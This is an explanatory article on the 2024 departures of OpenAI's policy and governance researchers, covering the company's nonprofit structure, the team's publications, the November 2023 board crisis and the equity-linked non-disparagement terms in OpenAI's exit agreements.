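# The resignations of OpenAI's policy and governance researchers in 2024

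## OpenAI's policy research team before the 2024 departures

Between April and November 2024, most of the best-known policy and governance researchers at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, resigned, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell. Their job had been to study how OpenAI should release its models and what rules governments should set for companies like it. In October, OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which Brundage led. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Several of the researchers explained their departures publicly, and their accounts have since contributed to lawsuits and debates over AI legislation.

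### The mission and the nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 Charter stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and described its "primary fiduciary duty" as being "to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest; the directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and to help it, if that rival came close to AGI first. The people who left in 2024 worked under this Charter. Sam Altman, the chief executive, published a newer set of principles in 2026 that focus more on the present and less on a future AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

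In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, with capped returns. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each partner in advance, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees. The board responsible for the mission therefore also influenced what staff equity would pay.

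Several legal entities stood between that board and the product. The directors ran the charity, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the for-profit side through a managing company it owned, OpenAI GP LLC. On the for-profit side, a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes this structure as it stood in September 2025, a month before OpenAI replaced it.

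By the end of 2024, OpenAI's commitment to the arrangement was in dispute. That December, Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, asked a federal court for permission to support Elon Musk's attempt to block a restructuring. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) is partisan, but much of its argument rests on OpenAI's own statements. The company had told the public that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the subsidiary, and had advised investors to think of their money as close to a donation. In an October 2022 text message, Altman cited the board's power to cancel all equity if safety required it as an advantage of the capped-profit design. Since 28 October 2025, the for-profit has been a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* maintains that the nonprofit has governed and controlled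 the for-profit throughout.

OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what attracted some policy staff, including Brundage. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, he wrote that this had concerned him at first. He changed his mind after looking at the safeguards, and because so many colleagues had already raised the same worry. *End of an Era*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, reprints the remark.

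### Researchers, lobbyists and engineers

Two kinds of staff at OpenAI worked on policy. Policy researchers wrote papers and internal advice on how companies should deploy AI and how states should regulate it. Public policy staff represented the company to governments, which included lobbying. Neither group spoke for the other, so a researcher could publish a case for licensing AI developers while public policy staff argued against a particular bill. Technical safety researchers, by contrast, ran experiments on models to find out how to make them behave as intended. Their best-known group was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people and disbanded in May 2024.

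Policy and technical work overlapped at OpenAI. In The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo said that he spent about two years at the company, mostly on forecasting and on scenarios of how AGI might arrive. He also wrote strategy documents arguing that OpenAI should test its own models for dangerous capabilities, and that such tests could become the basis of regulation. During the same period he pushed for technical experiments on whether a model's written-out reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches an answer.

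### What the team did from 2018

Jack Clark, a former technology reporter, led OpenAI's policy work in its early years. In April 2018 he was strategy and communications director, with a focus on AI policy, according to a witness biography (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). He later became Policy Director. Brundage joined the Policy team as a research scientist in 2018, after a post-doctoral position at Oxford. Clark's team looked for people with an unusual specialism who also knew enough about the technology to work on engineering projects. One member might study the geopolitics of computing hardware and another how generative models represent different groups of people.

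The first large test of this way of working was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version and published a much smaller one because it was concerned that people would use the stronger model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Ilya Sutskever wrote the piece explaining the decision. They presented it as an experiment, arguing that developers should at least consider holding back a model when they cannot yet judge its misuse, and that the field needed practice in doing so. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many machine-learning researchers had thought the caution excessive from the start. Still, the episode showed that policy staff could influence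 a release, which most corporate research groups on ethics or policy cannot claim.

By the time Brundage resigned, few members of that early group remained. Obsolete looked up four papers he co-authored in 2019 and 2020 and found that five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI still worked there. Five years is a long time at a start-up, as Obsolete acknowledged, and Clark and the Amodeis had left to found a competitor, Anthropic.

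The team's most lasting contribution to company practice was probably in testing. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme and leading work on its first several system cards. In external red teaming, OpenAI gave outside specialists early access to a model so they could try to draw harmful output from it, then used their findings to adjust the model or the rules around it. A system card is the published account of those tests and the remaining risks.

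An early example is the risk document for DALL·E 2, an image generator, which Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Brundage, Krueger and Girish Sastry wrote in 2022. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI engaged more than fifty outside experts to test the model. In the system card, it printed answers from an early version beside answers from the released version so that readers could see what the safety work had changed. The arrangement was limited because OpenAI chose the testers, decided what to publish and whether to launch, and was not legally required to do any of this.

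### Three papers

The team also published on regulation, hardware and AI agents, usually with academics and often with people from competing laboratories. The company reviewed papers before publication, under rules that Brundage had helped write.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, was the most ambitious of these. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Brundage of OpenAI were among its two dozen authors. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with them:

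- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, during training or after release.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
- The abilities spread, through theft, open publication or imitation.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that voluntary standards were a start but would not be enough. They argued that governments would need a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators can see what companies are building, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. They also proposed initial safety standards for developers, including risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outsiders.

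Critics usually complain that licensing protects the leading companies, since they can afford the paperwork. Employees of those companies helped write this proposal, which added some weight to the complaint. But those employees were also asking for state power over their own employers, which a company that only wanted to be left alone would be unlikely to suggest.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, again including Brundage, examined which components of AI a government could control in practice. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. Authorities can detect large concentrations of chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could use computing power to see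 who is building large systems, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. They also discussed the dangers at length, especially those to privacy and from the concentration of power, and recommended limits on what such controls should cover.

The third paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), dealt with AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues including Campbell asked who should be responsible for what when such a system causes harm. They suggested that a company deploying an agent should check that it suits the task, require human approval for consequential actions, keep its activity legible and traceable to someone accountable, and make sure that a person can always switch it off. For each practice, they also listed problems they could not solve, such as users clicking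 through approval requests without reading them.

### Team names and leaders

Brundage began on the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising executives and the board, but the dates of these moves are unclear. CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile from a Washington think tank, confirms that he led both the Policy Research and the AGI Readiness teams but does not date the change. Brundage thanks his managers in his farewell essay without naming them, so the essay does not show which executive the team reported to. Fortune (2024) described AGI Readiness as a team responsible for thinking about policies to prepare both the company and society at large. AGI Readiness had an Economic Research sub-team under Mishkin. Campbell, who had joined in 2021 to work on safety rules for OpenAI's developer platform, moved to Policy Research and also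 led the Policy Frontiers group, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

Kokotajlo's team is harder to identify. He says he was on the policy research team. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, calls him a former governance researcher, and Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts him on the governance team. OpenAI certainly had a governance function with its own head, since *Jade Leung*, a profile from GovAI, the research centre she helped to found, gives her former title as Governance Lead. She and Kokotajlo co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) with Toby Shevlane and others. The paper argues for testing models for dangerous abilities, which closely matches the strategy work Kokotajlo describes.

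Governance was most likely a small, separate group, close enough in subject to Policy Research that insiders used either name. These accounts don't establish whether it reported to Brundage. If Leung led Kokotajlo's group, it lost its head about six months before he resigned. *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that she left in October 2023 to become chief technology officer of the British government's new AI Safety Institute. OpenAI did not form its Strategic Futures team, which covers some of the same subjects, until 2026.

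### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, voted for the dismissal and then reversed himself under heavy pressure. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Brundage was one of the earliest to sign. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two outside directors most closely associated with concern about AI risk, lost their seats, and Sutskever also left the board.

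Toner did policy research at a Georgetown University research centre, and Altman had reportedly tried to remove her from the board over an academic paper she co-wrote, which he thought was too critical of OpenAI's commitment to safety. In March 2024, after a law firm's review, OpenAI announced that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

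The crisis was also the first real test of whether a nonprofit board could overrule the business. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not enforce its decision once staff and investors refused to accept it. This was uncomfortable evidence for people whose work assumed that internal checks would function under pressure, whatever they thought of Altman.

Richard Ngo, another governance researcher, had been at OpenAI since 2021. When he left in November 2024, he told colleagues that he had many unanswered questions about "the events of the last twelve months", according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. Campbell, who left the same month, was unsettled by changes over roughly the same year. Neither named the board crisis. The timing suggests they meant it, but the period also included the end of the Superalignment team and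 many other departures.

### Equity and exit paperwork

Technology companies pay senior staff partly in equity, which employees earn in portions as they stay, commonly over four years. An employee who leaves normally keeps the portion already earned, called vested equity, and loses the rest. At OpenAI, vested equity was often the larger part of what someone had earned there.

In 2024 that equity took the form of profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on a share of the company's future profits. Unlike shares in a listed company, PPUs could not simply be sold on an exchange. Staff and former staff could turn them into cash only when OpenAI arranged a sale to investors, known as a tender offer, and let them take part. A former employee could therefore hold PPUs worth millions on paper and still need OpenAI's permission to cash in any of them.

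A company may also ask a departing employee to sign a general release, a contract in which the person gives up legal claims against it. Such contracts often include two further promises, and OpenAI's exit papers tied both to vested equity. Under a non-disclosure clause, the employee agrees not to reveal confidential information, such as the test results of an unreleased model. Under a non-disparagement clause, the employee agrees not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information. A former researcher who told a newspaper that OpenAI spends too little on safety, citing only its press releases, would therefore break the non-disparagement clause but not the non-disclosure clause.

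## Why Daniel Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger resigned in spring 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers when he resigned in April 2024, which left him freer to criticise the company than colleagues who had signed. He gave his reasons over the next four months on the discussion forum LessWrong, on X and in interviews. Gretchen Krueger, who gave notice on 14 May, gave hers in a short thread on X. They shared some worries, but hers covered more of what OpenAI was already doing.

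### Kokotajlo's two years at the company

Kokotajlo was already interested in the dangers of AI when he joined OpenAI. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he left a philosophy doctorate to work at AI Impacts and then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Both are small research organisations that study where advanced AI might lead. According to a June 2024 New York Times story reprinted in the NZ Herald, he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress.

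In a thread on X that thezvi reproduces in full in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. He also expected regulation to follow. The plan in 2022, he told Goldman, was for OpenAI and other companies to evaluate AGI's long-term risks and commit voluntarily to what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template. When OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, he called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan.

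OpenAI's existing safeguards did not reassure Kokotajlo. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that such procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. As an example, he said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

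Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this when the story first appeared, saying that the tests in India used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

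By 2023 Kokotajlo was worried enough to tell Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", meaning that it should spend more time and money on guarding against AI's risks and less on racing to improve its models. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Only Kokotajlo described this conversation in the 2024 press reports, and OpenAI's general statement to the New York Times did not mention it.

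He told Goldman that he had already started to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, "and in retrospect, I should have just done it". The crisis ended his hope that the company might still change course. The removal of the safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal", he said. He said it felt as though Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been "consolidating power" since then, but acknowledged that he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes.

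### His explanations from April to August

Kokotajlo first explained his resignation in an email to his team. He wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he continued, and he was concerned that the company was rushing forward regardless and "rationalising our actions". In a shorter public statement on LessWrong, he wrote that he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI".

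For some weeks he said little more. When the LessWrong user simeon_c suggested that donors should compensate him for the money he had given up, Kokotajlo replied that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. He had wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in future, but he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention". His reply suggests that he had not planned a campaign before he left, and it helps explain why his early statements contained so few examples.

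In May, Kokotajlo told the news site Vox that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but that it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen". He had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which summarised the interview. Another insider, whom Vox did not name, described trust in Altman collapsing bit by bit. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, also quoted Kokotajlo on his loss of trust and noted that his governance colleague Cullen O'Keefe had also resigned.

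In June, when Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter from AI company employees, he made his case at greater length. He wrote on X that AI models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, and that the research fields that try to understand and control them are still in their infancy. Nobody yet knew, he argued, whether such systems would stay in line with human interests as they grew more intelligent. He added that there was little or no outside oversight, so the public depended on companies to govern themselves while profit and excitement pushed them to move fast. He told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, and that he wanted a transparent and democratically accountable structure in charge of the process instead of a few private companies competing in secret.

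By August he was talking more about life inside the company, telling Goldman that people who mainly thought about AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". He argued that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on what they are paid to achieve. It is therefore no surprise, in his view, when AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit from their winning the race, even if no one is acting in bad faith.

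Kokotajlo was fairly generous to OpenAI in other respects. He said that friends were still working on AGI safety there, and that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could continue similar work. He did not regret joining, had learned useful things, and thought he had probably made a positive difference. On X he had told his former colleagues that he had much love and respect for them and hoped they would keep pushing for transparency from the inside.

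Kokotajlo's central complaint, which he made publicly in June, was that OpenAI was acting too hastily, and he had already said so in his April email. This makes it less likely that he adjusted his reasons to suit the press once he had become well known. It doesn't show that he was right about how OpenAI would behave, because his complaint was partly a prediction based on what he had seen the company do since 2022.

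### Reasons and forecasts

Newspapers often printed Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving alongside his forecasts, which attracted more attention. In his previous job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he thought there was a 50 per cent chance it would arrive by 2027. He also thought there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, a probability known in the field as "p(doom)".

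In April 2025 Kokotajlo's new organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents surpass humans at everything around the end of 2027. That November he clarified that his median estimate for AGI had shifted to the 2030s, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. His median is the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

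Kokotajlo's forecasts help to explain why he resigned when he did. He thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027, so by April 2024 he had little time left to wait for OpenAI to increase its safety work, and he had already raised the matter with the chief executive the year before. If he had expected AGI to take thirty years, he could reasonably have stayed and kept asking.

But Kokotajlo's complaints about OpenAI's conduct do not depend on the 2027 date or on either of his probabilities. OpenAI's records could settle whether the company had greatly increased its safety research as its models improved, and whether the deployment safety board had delayed releases. Kokotajlo wrote on X that people could reasonably disagree about how soon AGI would come, but that he thought it foolish to devote so little to preparing for it.

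### Krueger's notice and the events of 14 May

Krueger worked in policy research under Miles Brundage. She gave notice on 14 May 2024, the day Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of the Superalignment team, announced that they were leaving. Leike wrote only "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported. Three days later he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

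Krueger waited until Wednesday 22 May to announce her resignation. She wrote on X that she had resigned a few hours before hearing the news about Sutskever and Leike, and that she had decided independently. She said she shared their concerns and had "additional and overlapping concerns", as Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns hours before two* (2024) reported.

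Given this timing, Krueger did not resign in response to the departures of two famous colleagues. Kokotajlo similarly described the people who left in 2024 as "individually giving up" without coordination. But they had worked in the same building and lived through the same board crisis, so they based their decisions on much of the same information. Their resignations are therefore not entirely independent evidence about OpenAI.

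Krueger's reference to "their concerns" is also a little puzzling in Sutskever's case. His farewell message contained no criticism, and he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". The New York Times reported that he had raised alarms about the potential risks of powerful AI, so she may have known of worries he didn't mention in his message.

In her opening post, Krueger wrote that she admired and adored her teammates and that Brundage had given her "mentorship and opportunities of a lifetime". She also wrote that she felt the stakes of the work she was giving up and that the decision had not been easy. CIO News' *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*, which misspells her name, quotes the post at length.

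### Her list of concerns

Krueger wrote that "we need to do more to improve foundational things", and then named them:

- the way decisions are made
- accountability
- transparency
- documentation
- policy enforcement
- more careful use of "our own technology"
- measures to limit the effects on inequality, rights and the environment

The first five concern how an organisation makes decisions, who answers for the results, what it writes down and publishes, and whether it applies its own rules. Krueger's former team worked on several of these. For example, she had helped write an early system card, which is a form of documentation. She did not say whether "policy enforcement" meant enforcing the rules OpenAI set for its customers or those it set for itself.

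The sixth item was about how AI companies use their own AI. A developer can use its models internally before anyone outside has access to them, so rules that cover only products on sale would not apply to that use. The last item was about AI's effects on society and the environment. Even AI that stays under human control can widen inequality, infringe people's rights or consume a great deal of electricity, and Krueger wanted more done to reduce such effects.

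She gave no examples for any of this. Harrison Dupré (2024), in *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Issuing Cryptic Warning*, remarked on the lack of detail and added "can't imagine why not!", apparently a nod to OpenAI's exit agreements, which Vox had exposed a few days earlier. Krueger didn't explain why she was brief. OpenAI may not have been her only target, since "we" could mean the company or the whole industry, and Harrison Dupré read the thread as a warning about a lack of oversight in the industry. The thread is good evidence of which subjects troubled Krueger, but an outsider could check almost nothing in it.

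Krueger's list of concerns was still broader than Kokotajlo's. He mainly questioned whether OpenAI would be careful as it approached AGI, and he cited its safety spending, its model releases and the concentration of power at the top. Her concerns applied to the products OpenAI was selling in May 2024, and would have applied even if AGI were impossible. They agreed about transparency and accountability. He did not mention inequality, rights or the environment among his reasons for resigning, although the open letter he signed in June named entrenched inequality as one of the risks of AI.

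Krueger seems to have expected people to divide her concerns between separate camps, and she did not accept that anyone had to choose one. She wrote that her concerns matter to people and communities and influence how the future can be charted "and by whom", and that nobody should misread them as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". People who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination or surveillance, have often regarded talk of human extinction as speculation that distracts from real victims, while some who worry about extinction have considered the present harms minor by comparison.

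Krueger also wrote that one way technology companies can disempower people who try to hold them accountable is to "sow division among those raising concerns or challenging their ...", and that she cared deeply about preventing this. If critics spend their time disputing which danger is the real one, a company has less reason to answer either group. She was describing technology companies in general and did not accuse OpenAI of this.

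### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked about Krueger's resignation. Its fullest reply that month was to Leike. Altman agreed with Leike on X that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a joint statement citing the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for assessing whether a model could cause severe harm. They wrote that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI, and accepted that safety work would have to grow with each new model and that this might delay releases.

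The company also defended the end of the Superalignment team as a reorganisation that moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was on the team during a two-year leave from his university, confirmed part of this in *Openness on OpenAI*, writing that OpenAI was splitting the team up and merging it into others. Some observers thought the change might work. Holmes took that view in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority under the new structure.

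At the end of May, OpenAI announced that it had begun training a new flagship model and was forming a safety and security committee. The committee could make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all of the company's projects, a weaker power than being able to stop one. In June, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She said employees could raise concerns in several ways, including through an anonymous integrity hotline. OpenAI gave Goldman almost the same statement in August, after Kokotajlo's interview had appeared.

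OpenAI made real commitments in these replies, above all accepting that releases might be delayed. But it did not say whether safety research had grown as a share of its spending, which was Kokotajlo's main test, or respond to any item on Krueger's list.

### The sceptics and other explanations

Many prominent researchers thought that fears like Kokotajlo's were overhyped. Goldman named Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, and Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta. In 2024 they argued that AGI was still decades away, and that AI could help with what they saw as the true existential risks, including climate change and future pandemics. They also thought that organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and effort into preventing human extinction, were funding an excessive focus on AGI, and that this focus would lead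 to laws that punished developers and stifled innovation.

If they were right about the dates, OpenAI had far more time than Kokotajlo believed, and his decision to leave in 2024 looks premature. Their objection is much weaker against his account of how the company made decisions, and it barely applies to Krueger's concerns. Someone who doesn't expect AGI this century can still think that an AI company should document its decisions, enforce its policies and limit its effect on the environment.

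Others saw an ordinary conflict inside a fast-growing business. After launching ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI hired hundreds of people, many with backgrounds in products, sales and marketing. Earlier recruits had come from AI research or safety and had joined a non-commercial laboratory. A second article in Fortune (2024) suggested that a clash between these two cultures caused some of OpenAI's troubles. The Decoder raised the possibility that competitors were pushing OpenAI to put speed before safety, or that its managers had come to think AGI was further away than they had once believed.

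The Decoder also pointed out that most employees had supported Altman in November 2023, which doesn't suggest a general loss of faith in him. But the many signatures on the letter calling for his return are weaker evidence of support than they seem. According to thezvi, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak, said staff had been under pressure to sign. Aschenbrenner had his own dispute with the company, so his account doesn't settle the matter.

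Kokotajlo's account is compatible with a clash of cultures. He too blamed incentives and majority opinion, and the arrival of a large commercial staff would have changed both. Altman later acknowledged a difference in outlook. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI ...", Tech Brew reported in April 2026.

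## The exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

In April 2024, Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI exit papers that would have bound him never to criticise the company. He expected to lose equity he had already earned, because OpenAI had made keeping it conditional on signing. The papers also required leavers to keep the terms secret, and few outsiders knew of them until *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described them in Vox on 17 May.

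### The three documents

The paperwork that OpenAI staff signed when they joined included a line requiring anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their profit participation units. Even a careful reader had little reason to expect the release to contain more than the usual waiver of legal claims.

The second document was the standard letter OpenAI gave employees who resigned. In it, OpenAI (2024) cited the agreements under which it had granted the units and told anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

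The third document was the release itself, and it went well beyond a waiver of claims. OpenAI's side of the bargain took up one line, which allowed the employee to keep the units that had vested by the last day of work. The company offered no severance pay or other new money. In return, the employee:

- gave up all claims against OpenAI from before the signing, known or unknown, including claims over pay, discrimination, retaliation, fraud and whistleblowing, except those that the law does not allow anyone to waive
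- promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and accepted liability if any of them talked
- promised to keep OpenAI's "proprietary information" confidential unless the chief operating officer agreed in writing to its release
- promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, founders, suppliers and investors
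- promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI, its officers, its directors or its investors to anyone, if the manner was "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation"

The last promise had no end date. If OpenAI could prove that an employee had broken it or the confidentiality terms, the company could claim damages, seek an order to stop the employee from speaking, and recover its legal costs. It could also take back everything it had given under the agreement, including the equity. Signing therefore replaced a 60-day threat to the units with one that lasted as long as the employee held them.

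The secrecy clause covered "the terms" of the release and did not expressly forbid employees from saying that a release existed. This made little difference in practice, because a former employee who said "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would be disclosing one of the terms. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. People who read a bland farewell message could not tell whether its author was content or had signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

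The confidentiality clause was a particular problem for policy researchers because its examples of proprietary information included forecasts, strategies, policies, staffing and even "philosophies", which covers most of what they work on. Those who refused to sign the release were still bound by the confidentiality agreement they had signed on joining.

### Deadlines and tender offers

The equity documents gave leavers 60 days to sign a release, but Vox found two cases in which the release OpenAI sent expired after seven. That left little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a contract meant to last a lifetime. When one leaver asked for another week to review it, a company representative replied that it "requires your signature within 7 days". OpenAI told another, who wanted two more weeks, that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that the company was "just doing things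 by the book".

Most people signed. One former employee took legal advice and declined, and OpenAI then sent him new papers. In these, the company no longer told him that he could lose his units, but warned that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI arranged. He would therefore own the units but have no way to turn them into money.

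According to Vox, the incorporation documents of the holding company for staff equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. They also allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the agreement for one of the holding companies, carries a notice on its cover that the duty to the nonprofit's mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. A person close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put the mission first had instead created several ways to retaliate against critics.

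OpenAI was already using its discretion over sales. CNBC reported in June 2024 that the company had held three tender rounds, the first in mid-2021 and the latest ending in March 2024. Former employees typically had to wait months longer than current staff to sell. In at least two of the rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Someone with $6 million in vested units could therefore have sold everything in one round as an employee, but would have needed three rounds at the $2 million limit after leaving. OpenAI had taken almost three years to hold three rounds.

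### What each choice cost

Suppose an employee leaves in spring 2024 with $200,000 in savings and vested units worth $1 million on paper. Under OpenAI's exit documents as written, she has three options.

| Choice | Her units | Her savings | Her freedom to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and keep quiet | Keeps $1 million on paper, to sell when OpenAI allows | $200,000 | None, for life |
| Refuse | Loses $1 million after 60 days or, under the later threat, keeps units she cannot sell | $200,000 | Free to criticise on the basis of public facts |
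| Sign, then criticise | OpenAI can recover them if it proves a breach | At risk from damages and OpenAI's legal costs | Her criticism is the breach |

Signing and then speaking could leave her worse off than refusing to sign. If OpenAI proved a breach and her share of damages and costs came to $150,000, she would lose the units and have $50,000 left, compared with $200,000 if she had never signed. She therefore had reason to refuse at once if she thought she might want to speak one day, though if she had no complaints she could sign and feel she had lost nothing. She might have a week to decide whether she would want to speak at any point in the rest of her career.

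In the LessWrong discussion that simeon_c began, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he gave up by not signing was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He clarified that he had given up $85 for every $15 the family kept. The profile *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million. At that price, the family kept about $353,000 ($2 million × 15 ÷ 85) and would have had about $2.35 million, almost seven times as much, if he had signed. He told readers that his family was doing fine and that nobody should worry about them, but he wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

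Start-up staff often accept a lower starting salary in the hope that their equity will make up for it years later, Business Insider explained. Employees therefore tend to regard vested equity much like wages they have already been paid. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual". According to a commentator's account of a private conversation, a lawyer who drafts exit contracts thought that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause. But the lawyer considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual and did not accept that a "release of claims" could extend to permanent, secret silence.

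### Doubts about whether the promises were binding

A promise in a contract normally binds someone only if the other side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. In exchange for their silence, OpenAI let departing employees keep their vested units. If the units already belonged to them, a court could find that the company had given no consideration.

OpenAI's best argument would be that employees never owned the units unconditionally, because the original grant made keeping them conditional on signing a release later. This argument is fairly strong for the waiver of claims but much weaker for the other terms, because the grant papers required a release and did not mention a ban on criticism. A lawyer who analysed the press reports in May 2024 argued that a party generally cannot add surprise terms to a contract without offering something new in return, and that there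 had been no "meeting of the minds". The lawyer had not seen the contracts and warned that California statutes could overturn the whole analysis.

On this reading, a departing employee could have done what she agreed to on joining by having her own lawyer draft a plain waiver of claims and delivering it within the 60 days. OpenAI did not advertise this option, and it would have had to explain why such a waiver was not enough. The waiver would not have helped her with tender offers, where the company relied on its discretion.

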